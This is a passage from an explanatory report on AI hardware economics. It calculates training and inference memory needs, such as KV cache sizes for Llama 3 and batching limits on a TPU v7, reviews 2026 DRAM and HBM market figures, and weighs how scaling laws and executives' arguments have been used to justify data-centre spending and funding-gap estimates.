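A model in training needs much more memory than its parameters alone. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, counts 16 bytes per parameter for a common setup that mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks the total down as follows:

| What the processors store | Bytes per parameter | For 70 billion parameters |
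|---|---|---|
| Parameters, as 16-bit numbers | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, which give the direction of each adjustment | 2 | 140 GB |
| A more precise 32-bit copy of the parameters | 4 | 280 GB |
| Two running averages for the optimizer | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into adjustments to the parameters. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of the gradient's square. The 32-bit copy of the parameters is necessary because many adjustments are so small that they would be lost to rounding in 16-bit numbers.

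The 1.1 terabytes don't include the activations, which are the intermediate results that the forward pass produces and the backward pass needs. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 could not be trained on a 32 GB processor because of its activations, even though its parameters take up only 3 GB. At 16 bytes per parameter, training required 24 GB before activations, and the activations did not fit in the remaining 8 GB. Developers can save memory by storing only some activations and recomputing the others. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that this reduces memory use by up to a factor of five with 20% more compute. Another way to save memory is to use an optimizer that stores less, as Kaplan and colleagues did for their models with over a billion parameters.

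Fourteen processors with 80 GB each could hold the 1.1 terabytes needed to train Chinchilla if the developer split the data among them, as *ZeRO* proposes, but training would take more than three years. To finish in 17 days, the developer would need a thousand processors, which together have 80 terabytes. The amount of computation therefore determines the size of the cluster, and a cluster that large has more than enough memory.

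How much memory a larger model needs depends on which scaling law the developer follows. Starting from Chinchilla and multiplying compute by a hundred gives:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Weights at 16 bits | Memory for training, before activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.14 TB | 1.1 TB |
| 100 times the compute, by Hoffmann's rule | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.4 TB | 11 TB |
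| 100 times the compute, by Kaplan's rule | 2 trillion | 4.9 trillion | 4 TB | 32 TB |

For the same amount of compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model almost three times as large as Hoffmann's. A company that used Kaplan's rule to plan its memory purchases in 2021 would have ordered memory for models that were too large.

Under Hoffmann's rule, the memory needed for a model's parameters and optimizer data grows only as the square root of compute. Using a hundred times the compute over the same number of days takes a hundred times as many chips, but the parameters and optimizer data take up only ten times the memory. They therefore occupy a shrinking share of the cluster's memory as training runs grow.

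Small models trained on extra text fit neither rule. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,500 per parameter. Training it took almost three times as much compute as training Chinchilla, though it has only about a ninth as many parameters. Knowing how much compute a company will use is therefore not enough to work out the size of its model.

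### Memory in use

A developer can discard the gradients and the optimizer's averages once training ends. Running Llama 3 70B then requires 140 GB for its parameters, or weights, at 16 bits each, plus memory for the KV cache.

At every layer, the model computes a key and a value for each token. Both are lists of numbers. To process a new token, the model compares it with the keys of earlier tokens to find the relevant ones, then combines their values. Storing the keys and values saves the model from processing the whole text again for each new token. The memory they take is

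$$M = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key/value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens}$$

For each token, a model stores one key and one value per key/value head in every layer. A head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key/value heads and a width of 8,192 divided among 64 attention heads, so the head size is 128. With two bytes per number, a token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A context of 131,072 tokens takes 43 GB.

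The other Llama 3 models show how this changes with size:

| Model | Weights | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 0.13 MB | 17 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 0.33 MB | 43 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 0.52 MB | 68 GB |

The largest model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its cache is only four times as large. All users of a copy of the model share its weights, whereas each conversation usually needs its own cache. On the 70-billion-parameter model, ten conversations with full contexts need 430 GB of cache, three times the size of the weights. The number of users and the length of their contexts can therefore affect memory use more than the size of the model does.

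### The memory wall

Generating text also takes a lot of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data from memory. To produce one token, the processor has to fetch every weight and use it in one multiplication and one addition. With 16-bit weights, that is two operations for every two bytes fetched, or an arithmetic intensity (operations per byte) of 1.

Processors are built to do many more operations for each byte they fetch. A TPU v7 can do 2,300 trillion operations a second but fetch only 7.4 trillion bytes, so it needs about 310 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. When it runs Llama 3 70B for a single user, fetching the weights takes 19 milliseconds per token, which limits the user to at most 53 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes only 0.06 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their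 speed would make almost no difference.

When a model reads a prompt, all the tokens are available at the start, so the processor can fetch each weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. In Qwen3, generating text takes roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as reading a prompt, according to *FengHuang* (2025). Training also handles many tokens at once, so its speed usually depends more on arithmetic and on the connections between chips.

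Gholami and colleagues compared two older models, BERT-Base and GPT-2, which have largely the same configuration and need about the same number of operations for a text of a given length. BERT processes the whole text at once, while GPT-2 generates it token by token. GPT-2 took much longer on the same Intel processor because it had to fetch far more data.

They also found that this imbalance has grown for decades. Every two years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled, while memory bandwidth grew only 1.6-fold. Over 20 years, arithmetic speed grew about 60,000-fold and bandwidth about 100-fold. William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted the problem in 1995 and called it the "memory wall". Since 2017, the arithmetic speed of Google's AI chips has grown 50-fold and their memory bandwidth 12-fold.

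The standard remedy is batching. The processor fetches a weight once and uses it for the next token of many users, so the intensity rises roughly with the number of users. About 310 users would keep a TPU v7 busy, except that each of them also needs a cache. The chip has 192 GB of memory, and the weights of Llama 3 70B leave 52 GB free. Leaving out all other overheads, this is the best the chip could do:

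| Context per user | Users who fit | Tokens per second, all users | Arithmetic capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 317 | 12,000 | 75% |
| 8,000 tokens | 19 | 740 | 5% |
| 131,072 tokens | 1 | 40 | under 1% |

Each user gets about 40 tokens a second in every row. But with long contexts, the chip runs out of memory for caches long before it reaches its limit on arithmetic, so a company needs sixteen times as many chips to serve users with 8,000-token contexts as it does to serve the same number with 500-token contexts. Real services spread a model over several chips, so weights take up a smaller share of the memory and leave more for caches, but longer contexts still require more chips.

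More bandwidth doesn't always help as much as these figures imply. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested models that serve one user at a time, as a model in a robot might. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Nvidia's L4 processor reached about 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows, but the much faster H100 reached only 27% of its own limit. On the H100, the fixed time needed to start each small computation took up a large part of the total. This overhead should matter less for services with many users per chip.

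### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model processes each token with only a few of its many blocks of parameters, called experts, so memory and compute no longer grow in proportion. *UberWeb* explains that N in the formula 6ND for training compute then counts only the active parameters, those that process a given token. Memory must still hold all the model's parameters, because the next token may need different experts.

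Compare DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters active, with two ordinary ("dense") models, all with 16-bit weights:

| | Dense, 37 billion | DeepSeek V3 | Dense, 671 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per generated token | 74 billion | 74 billion | 1,342 billion |
| Memory for weights | 74 GB | 1,342 GB | 1,342 GB |

DeepSeek-V3 needs as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 37 billion parameters and as much memory as one with 671 billion. This design made V3 cheap to train, but this kind of efficiency gain doesn't reduce the demand for memory. If a developer would otherwise have trained the 37-billion-parameter model, the design raises the demand 18-fold.

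Using only some of the weights for each token also makes batching harder. A single user's token needs only the active weights, so V3 can answer one user much faster than a dense model of the same total size. But in a large batch, different tokens go to different experts, so the processor has to fetch nearly all of them. On average, each weight serves one token in 18. To reach an intensity of 310, the service would need about 5,600 simultaneous users, compared with 310 for a dense model. *ThAME* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of chip, describes fetching large, scattered blocks of expert weights as the main obstacle on conventional hardware.

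A large company can find that many users, but a small one often can't, so the biggest services have a cost advantage unrelated to the quality of their models.

### Lower precision and smaller caches

Developers can also store each number in fewer bits. By 2024, according to Gholami and colleagues, reducing the weights of a finished model to 4 bits was relatively easy and barely affected its accuracy. Going below 4 bits was harder, and so was training with much less than 16. At 4 bits, the weights of Llama 3 70B shrink from 140 GB to 35 GB, which leaves more room for caches. For users with 8,000 tokens of context on one TPU v7, the best case becomes:

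| Weights | Cache | Users who fit | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 19 | 740 |
| 4-bit | 16-bit | 59 | 2,300 |
| 4-bit | 8-bit | 119 | 4,600 |

The same chip could produce about six times as much text. These gains depend on software that handles the compressed numbers efficiently, and Chen found that some software loses much of the benefit.

Changes to the model's design can shrink the cache further. In Llama 3 70B, eight attention heads share each key/value head. Without this sharing, the cache for a full context would take 344 GB instead of 43 GB. DeepSeek-V3 compresses each token's keys and values into 576 numbers per layer, or about 0.07 MB over its 61 layers. Its cache per token is less than a quarter the size of Llama 3 70B's, although the model has almost ten times as many parameters.

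A future model's size and context length are not enough to calculate how much memory it will need. If the Jevons argument holds for memory, memory savings per model won't reduce total demand.

### The memory market

Nearly all of this memory is DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips with a very wide connection to the processor. The newest generation, HBM4, doubles the width to 2,048 bits per stack. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that connecting the stacks to the processor requires advanced packaging, and that limited packaging capacity has repeatedly held back AI chip production.

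Three companies make nearly all HBM: Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They also make most of the world's ordinary DRAM. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) gives the research firm TrendForce's figures for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026:

| Supplier | Revenue | Change from previous quarter | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
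| Samsung | $72.8 billion | +19% | 37.8% |
| SK hynix | $55.3 billion | +43% | 28.7% |
| Micron | $39.8 billion | +10% | 20.6% |
| All suppliers | $192.6 billion | +24.5% | 100% |

SK hynix led the previous generation of HBM. The research firm Counterpoint expects Samsung to take the lead in 2027 because customers like its HBM4, according to 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

OpenAI tried to secure supplies early. On 1 October 2025, it announced letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix for Stargate, its data-centre programme, with a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. Press estimates put that at up to 40% of world output. Letters of intent are not orders, so the target is weak evidence of how much OpenAI has bought. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) reports that Sam Altman more recently met about 50 Samsung executives, and that neither company has announced a supply deal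 from the meeting. Two days before the meeting, a podcast aired in which Altman called it "quite terrible" that personal computers hold so much of the world's limited DRAM.

The contract price of a common 16-gigabit memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026. OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged other buyers to stock up, but the large cloud companies were also ordering much more, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the rise OpenAI caused.

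DRAM revenue grew from $97 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to almost $155 billion in the second, when suppliers' stocks were at historic lows, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Counterpoint reported that third-quarter revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4% in the quarter. Most of the revenue growth therefore came from higher prices rather than more memory. The average price was $1.90 per gigabit, compared with 20 to 30 cents before the boom.

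HBM4 costs more. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a price range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for 2027. At $4 per gigabit, the 43 GB cache for one user's full context on Llama 3 70B would occupy about $1,400 of memory while the conversation stayed active.

TrendForce expects the price of ordinary DRAM to rise by 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. Its quarterly forecasts for 2027 compound to a slower rise of 8% to 31% over the whole year. Nearly half of purchases come under long-term agreements with price ceilings, and makers of phones and personal computers, whose shipments have already fallen by about 20%, can't absorb much more of an increase. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027 but not to fall much, because most of the large new factories won't open until 2028.

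Forecasts disagree about whether supply will grow or shrink. TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. They may mean the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements. A fall that large across the whole market would be hard to reconcile with the manufacturers' plans to expand.

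High prices also make spending a poor measure of computing capacity. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and NAND flash (the memory used for storage) will account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rises by 50%. Their spending on everything else would then fall by about 9%. That seems a surprisingly sharp shift for companies still building data centres, and it depends on TrendForce's price forecasts. But if the forecast is even roughly right, much of the growth in spending will go to memory makers without adding processors.

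### Training or use

The largest known training run accounts for very little of this demand. The 270,000 processors estimated for GPT-6 Astra would have about 22,000 terabytes of HBM, at 80 GB each. At $1.90 per gigabit, the industry's third-quarter revenue corresponds to more than 12 million terabytes of DRAM, so the run's HBM comes to less than 0.2% of one quarter's supply. The servers also need ordinary memory, but if each pair of processors shared a host with 1.5 terabytes, as in Nvidia's newest design, the total would still be under 2%. HBM takes more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM, but the run's share would still be small.

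Companies also need chips for experiments and reinforcement learning, and several of them train large models at the same time. Still, running a popular model can easily take more compute than its final training run. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and generating a token takes 2N, so generation matches training once the model has produced three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3 70B, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, that is about 45 trillion tokens. A service that gives a billion answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long, would generate that many in a month and a half.

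The difference in chips is larger because generating text makes poor use of the arithmetic units. About 800 TPU v7s could train Llama 3 70B in 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. With 8,000 tokens of context per user, the service would need about 16,000 of these chips running continuously, or 2,500 with the compressed weights and cache. Answers with ten times as much reasoning would need at least ten times as many chips.

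Premise 5 is correct that more training compute requires more chips, but the memory shortage is weak evidence about how much compute better models need. A company could stop training larger models and still need more memory every year because its customers use the existing ones more. A larger model with few users would need relatively little memory.

Outsiders can rarely check how a company divides its hardware among different uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report three things, including how they allocate compute, and provides a snapshot from Anthropic. Comparable figures from the other large companies would show how much of the demand for chips comes from training.

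Market data suggest that the latest increase in demand for memory comes largely from the use of AI models. HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year, but HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell because sales of ordinary memory grew faster. Counterpoint attributes this faster growth to agents, which run programs, search files and browse the web on ordinary server processors. Cloud AI systems used to have four AI chips for each of these processors and now have two, and Counterpoint expects the ratio to approach one to one.

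## How the laws were used to justify the spending

The scaling laws don't include prices, so anyone who uses them to argue for investment also has to make assumptions about what a better model is worth and who will pay for it. Company leaders have made quite different assumptions, and some have argued for the spending without mentioning a scaling law.

### From a curve to a reason to invest

Sam Altman gave the fullest version of the argument in *Three Observations*, a blog post of February 2025:

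1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
3. The "socioeconomic value" of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". Altman therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

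Only the claim about intelligence comes from the scaling laws, and it goes a little beyond them. If the avoidable loss falls as C to the power −α, then the negative of its logarithm rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. Measuring intelligence by this negative logarithm gives Altman's logarithmic relationship exactly, and with the exponent of 0.155, each tenfold increase cuts the avoidable loss by 30%. But that measure is a choice, and the fitted law doesn't show that every 30% cut makes an equal difference to what a model can do. Altman also writes that one can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains, though researchers can only check the laws up to the amounts already spent.

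The investment case depends on Altman's claim about value, for which he gives no data. The claim also concerns value to society. Altman compares AI with the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people rarely think about transistor companies. That would be good for the public, but investors need some company to keep enough of the value to repay them. If the price of a given ability falls tenfold a year, a company also has little time to earn back what it spent to reach that ability first.

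In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced that they would invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) justifies the investment by citing American leadership, jobs, economic benefit and national security, and doesn't mention scaling laws. It also calls the project critical on the path to benefits from AGI, but doesn't estimate how much compute AGI would take. It therefore assumes that AGI needs infrastructure on this scale, which the argument from scaling laws is supposed to show. When OpenAI later expanded the project with Oracle, it tied the $500 billion to 10 gigawatts of data centres, or $50 billion a gigawatt.

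Nvidia, whose processors fill most of these buildings, extended the argument from one scaling law to three. *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, a post by Briski on the company's blog, lists pretraining, post-training and "test-time scaling", which means running a model for longer on a question. Briski writes that developing all the customised versions of a popular model could take around 30 times as much compute as pretraining the original, and that answering a hard question can take over 100 times as much as producing a quick answer.

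Neither multiple is a scaling law in the sense of the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers. The factor of 30 combines the work of many organisations on hundreds or thousands of models, and doesn't measure how much any model improves. Briski's list of post-training methods includes distillation and quantization, which developers use to make models cheaper to run. The factor of 100 describes how much compute a model might use, and Briski adds the premise that customers will want it to use that much. In a product article, NVIDIA repeated both multiples and presented its Blackwell Ultra system as the way to meet the demand.

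The argument also became common among engineers. A guide to distributed training from AWS Labs, part of Amazon's cloud business, adopts Nvidia's three laws and says that the trends Kaplan and colleagues found "justified sustained investment in large-scale accelerator capacity".

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei used made-up numbers to illustrate the case for spending more. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. The returns are again logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in cost adding 20 percentage points. Amodei also assumes that these gains are very valuable in practice, since another tenfold increase might be the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's. He expects companies to spend any savings from better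 algorithms on smarter models. If the pattern continued, a $10 billion model would solve every task, and justifying a larger budget would require harder tasks that are worth even more.

Executives have mostly justified the spending to investors without mentioning loss. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Alphabet could use spare capacity elsewhere in its business. In February 2026, analysts pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on whether the big cloud companies could keep up capital spending of nearly $700 billion a year (Gerut, 2026). PYMNTS's *Nvidia Posts Record Q4 as Jensen Declares ‘Compute Equals Revenues’* reports Huang's reasoning that without compute there are no tokens, and without tokens revenue can't grow. Even if compute is necessary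 for revenue, a company could buy it and fail to find customers who will pay enough to cover its cost. Huang's argument therefore also depends on demand absorbing the new capacity, and he cited the usefulness of agents as evidence that it will.

### What the totals include

Tom's Hardware put the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in 2025 at about $410 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, collected their plans for 2026 from earnings releases and calls, and added SpaceX, which includes xAI:

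| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| Those four | up to $740 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $88 billion |
| All five | up to $828 billion |

The four companies plan to spend 80% more than they did in 2025. In February, analysts had expected them to spend around $650 billion, compared with $31 billion a decade earlier, according to Axios' *Nvidia posts earnings record* (2026). Higher memory prices account for some of the increase since February. The totals cover all capital spending, including things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

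Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to spend more than $3 trillion by late October 2026, according to Bloomberg's count. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) divides this into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of orders for buildings, equipment and energy. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion.

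The count mixes orders due soon with contracts that run for decades. Nearly half of Meta's commitments are for data-centre leases that haven't started, with payments spread over as long as 30 years. About $400 billion of rent spread evenly over 30 years would come to $13 billion a year, less than a tenth of Meta's capital spending in 2026. Some of the money isn't for data centres, since Meta's total includes consumer hardware and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. But 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on the same count, notes that it leaves out existing leases and debt, and that Microsoft's orders for purchases and construction date from June.

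Adding the $3 trillion to the annual figures would count some spending twice. A processor that Alphabet orders in October counts as a commitment then and as capital spending when it arrives.

### Four reasons to build

A company might build a data centre to train a larger model, to run research experiments, to serve users, or because it fears falling behind. The pretraining laws apply directly only to training the larger model.

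Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released, including GPT-4.5, cost well under $1 billion. By this estimate, the runs to which a scaling law applies directly accounted for less than a seventh of the spending, and most of the rest went to experiments, unreleased models and other research.

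A rough calculation for 2026 gives an even smaller share. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 650 million hours on an H100. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own processors, that comes to $1.3 billion, or under 0.2% of what the four largest spenders plan to invest this year. Even at five times that price, the share would be under 1%. The laws still matter indirectly, because a laboratory planning a larger run has to test its methods at larger scales first, so the cost of experiments tends to rise with the size of the final model. This link depends on how researchers work, and the laws' fitted exponents don't measure its size.

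Serving users accounts for much of the rest. The research firm Gartner (2025) forecast that 55% of spending on rented AI infrastructure in 2026 would go on inference. That market is small, at $37.5 billion, so the forecast is a limited guide to how the largest companies use their own data centres. Demand for inference, like demand for memory, would continue even if companies stopped training larger models.

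Fear of falling behind can motivate spending whether or not the laws are true. If Meta's managers think Alphabet might get a decisive lead from a larger cluster, they may match its spending as insurance. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of moving too slowly was greater. Matching a rival's spending can be sensible for each company and still give a poor return for all of them together. If four rivals each spend an extra $100 billion and end up with the same market shares as before, they will have spent $400 billion without gaining an advantage over one another.

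Executives don't always separate these motives. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told analysts in October that the company was investing to support "both our core business and emerging AI initiatives", according to Stanciuc.

### When logarithmic returns pay

Suppose that each tenfold increase in spending on a model adds one step of ability, as in Altman's first observation. Suppose also that each step multiplies the model's value to its owner by b. If a model that cost $1 billion is worth V₁, one that cost S billion is worth

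$$V(S) = V_1\, b^{\log_{10} S} = V_1\, S^{\log_{10} b}$$

Value grows in proportion to spending when b is 10. If b is lower, value still rises exponentially with ability but more slowly than the cost, so beyond some budget further spending loses money. A company should keep increasing its spending indefinitely only if the first billion paid for itself and b stays at 10 or more.

The table compares three companies whose first $1 billion model is worth $5 billion. Each step in ability adds $20 billion to the value at one company, multiplies it by 5 at another, and multiplies it by 12 at the third. Profit is value minus spending, and all amounts are in billions of dollars.

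| Spending | Profit if each step adds 20 | Profit if each step multiplies value by 5 | Profit if each step multiplies value by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| 100 | −55 | 25 | 620 |
| 1,000 | −935 | −375 | 7,640 |

After spending $10 billion, a company can't tell from its profits whether each tenfold increase in spending adds $20 billion of value or multiplies value by five. Yet its most profitable budget is about $9 billion if the gain is additive and $64 billion if it is fivefold. Even the fivefold gain, which is exponential growth, leads to a loss at $1 trillion, so Altman's argument depends on value being "super-exponential". That growth has a limit too, because with a twelvefold gain a $10 trillion model would have to be worth about $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output.

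The example is too pessimistic in some respects. A company whose new model disappoints can still reuse its data centres. Better algorithms also make each step cheaper, though rivals can use them too.

OpenAI's record gives a crude estimate of b. Epoch AI puts the company's compute spending at around $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion a year later, an increase of 2.2 times. Over the same period, according to press reports, its annualized revenue rose almost threefold, from about $3.4 billion to $10 billion. If revenue kept the same relation to compute, ten times the compute would bring more than twenty times the revenue, well above the threshold. This partly supports Altman. But revenue isn't profit, and some of the growth came from people hearing about ChatGPT for the first time, which would have raised sales even if the models hadn't improved. One year in which compute spending grew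 2.2 times is also a limited basis for predicting the effect of a tenfold increase.

Comparing companies gives less support to the idea that more compute brings more revenue. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than about a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute. Yet Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese business report. This evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic's largest models may have used more compute. GPT-6.2 is a clearer case, since it continued the decline in OpenAI's model loss, but several early testers disliked it and sales suffered.

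### Revenue and the funding gap

In September 2025, the consultancy Bain & Company estimated that AI companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing power they were expected to use, and that they would fall $800 billion short. In November, HSBC estimated that OpenAI alone would have to raise another $207 billion by 2030.

In October 2026, Gartner estimated that AI providers would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue, according to Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*. Gartner thinks companies might have to write down more than $4 trillion of infrastructure by the end of 2032 if the present pace continues.

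The gap between $7 trillion and $3.6 trillion is a poor measure of the loss. It overstates the loss because a data centre finished in 2030 will earn most of its revenue afterwards, but it also leaves out the electricity, staff and interest that revenue has to cover. All these estimates depend on sales that haven't happened yet, and the results for 2026 are mixed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
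| Revenue, third quarter | about $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | nearly 50% | nearly 50% |
| Cash | expects to use up $45 billion in 2026 | positive free cash flow in the quarter |

(Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending.)

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The report put annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's own expectations. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. 虎嗅网 adds that OpenAI will use 80% more cash this year than it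 forecast in January and expects to use another $40 billion in 2027.

OpenAI told Forlini that its enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was growing fast, and that it was still very early in realising the technology's economic potential. A person familiar with its finances put its balance sheet at $130 billion, enough to cover about three years of losses at the forecast rate. Two flat months are weak evidence about the value of AI in general, since customers were moving to Anthropic and Google, where their spending still helps pay for data centres.

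The two companies' revenue is small compared with the investment, however. Together they earned about $27 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $108 billion a year. The four largest spenders are spending $740 billion this year. If what they buy lasts six years on average, this year's spending alone will cost them about $123 billion a year, before running costs. Those four also rent computers to many other customers and use AI in their own advertising and software, so the two companies' revenue doesn't have to cover the whole cost. Even so, customers will have to buy much more AI than they do now to cover it.

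Many potential buyers are cautious. Gartner (2026) found in May that most organisations were using AI for small improvements in efficiency and had trouble proving its value. Mills reports that Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of Reflection AI, thinks businesses may need one or two decades to redesign their operations around AI. If so, the value may come too late for a company whose processors will be obsolete in six years.

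Meanwhile, the builders are running short of their own cash. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that four of the five largest spenders, all except Microsoft, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending. Oracle was the first large technology company whose free cash flow turned negative. It expects its cash flow to recover in 2028 and plans to have customers pay in advance and suppliers provide credit.

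About a third of AI capital spending now comes from debt, according to Mills, and lenders have become more careful. New AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. The strain is worst at specialised cloud providers such as CoreWeave, whose bond yields rose above 15%. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter summarising reporting by several newspapers, says CoreWeave signs leases of 15 years or more but rents the capacity to customers for shorter periods.

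Much of this debt depends on the same few customers. SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed builder that hasn't yet finished a data centre, needs $174 billion to deliver on contracts worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI. In July, the ratings agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one level above junk and admitted that it had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest. It also warned that demand could reverse if the leading developers can't raise outside money, according to The Stack. Paying for the build-out therefore depends on OpenAI's growth, which is also part of the evidence used to justify it.

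Anthropic is the best counterexample to the pessimists' argument. It grew almost as fast as anyone could have hoped in the third quarter, brought in more cash than it spent, and then raised about $81 billion on the stock market. The funding-gap estimates may be roughly right for the whole industry but quite wrong for its most successful companies.

### Whether the growth can continue

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that would be physically possible by the end of the decade. It examined power, chip production, training data and the time signals take to pass through a very large cluster. Power was the tightest limit and still allowed about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4. Chip production would allow about 9 × 10²⁹.

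That is about 210 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. To reach that size by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year, slightly below the 4.3-fold average since 2010. At the $2 an hour used above, the run would cost about $280 billion. Cheaper chips would lower the cost, but Epoch AI made clear that a developer might not want to pay for such a run even if it were physically feasible.

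In 2025, Epoch AI was more pessimistic about the pace than it had been a year earlier. It argued that compute spending would slow because larger projects take longer and investors want to see the returns on one project before they pay for the next.

| Investment in compute | What the company has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented processors | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own processors | about half a year |
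| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year of delay. At the 2.2-fold annual growth of 2025, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the accumulating delays would push that to around 2035. Epoch AI acknowledged that the delay for each tenfold increase might be only half as long. It also noted that a laboratory could keep its largest runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of its existing compute.

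Longer lead times also make the investment test harder to pass. At an interest rate of 15%, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds, each dollar spent has to bring back $1.15 if the revenue arrives a year later and $1.75 if it arrives four years later. A company with Alphabet's credit borrows at a much lower rate, which is one reason the largest builders are companies that were already rich.

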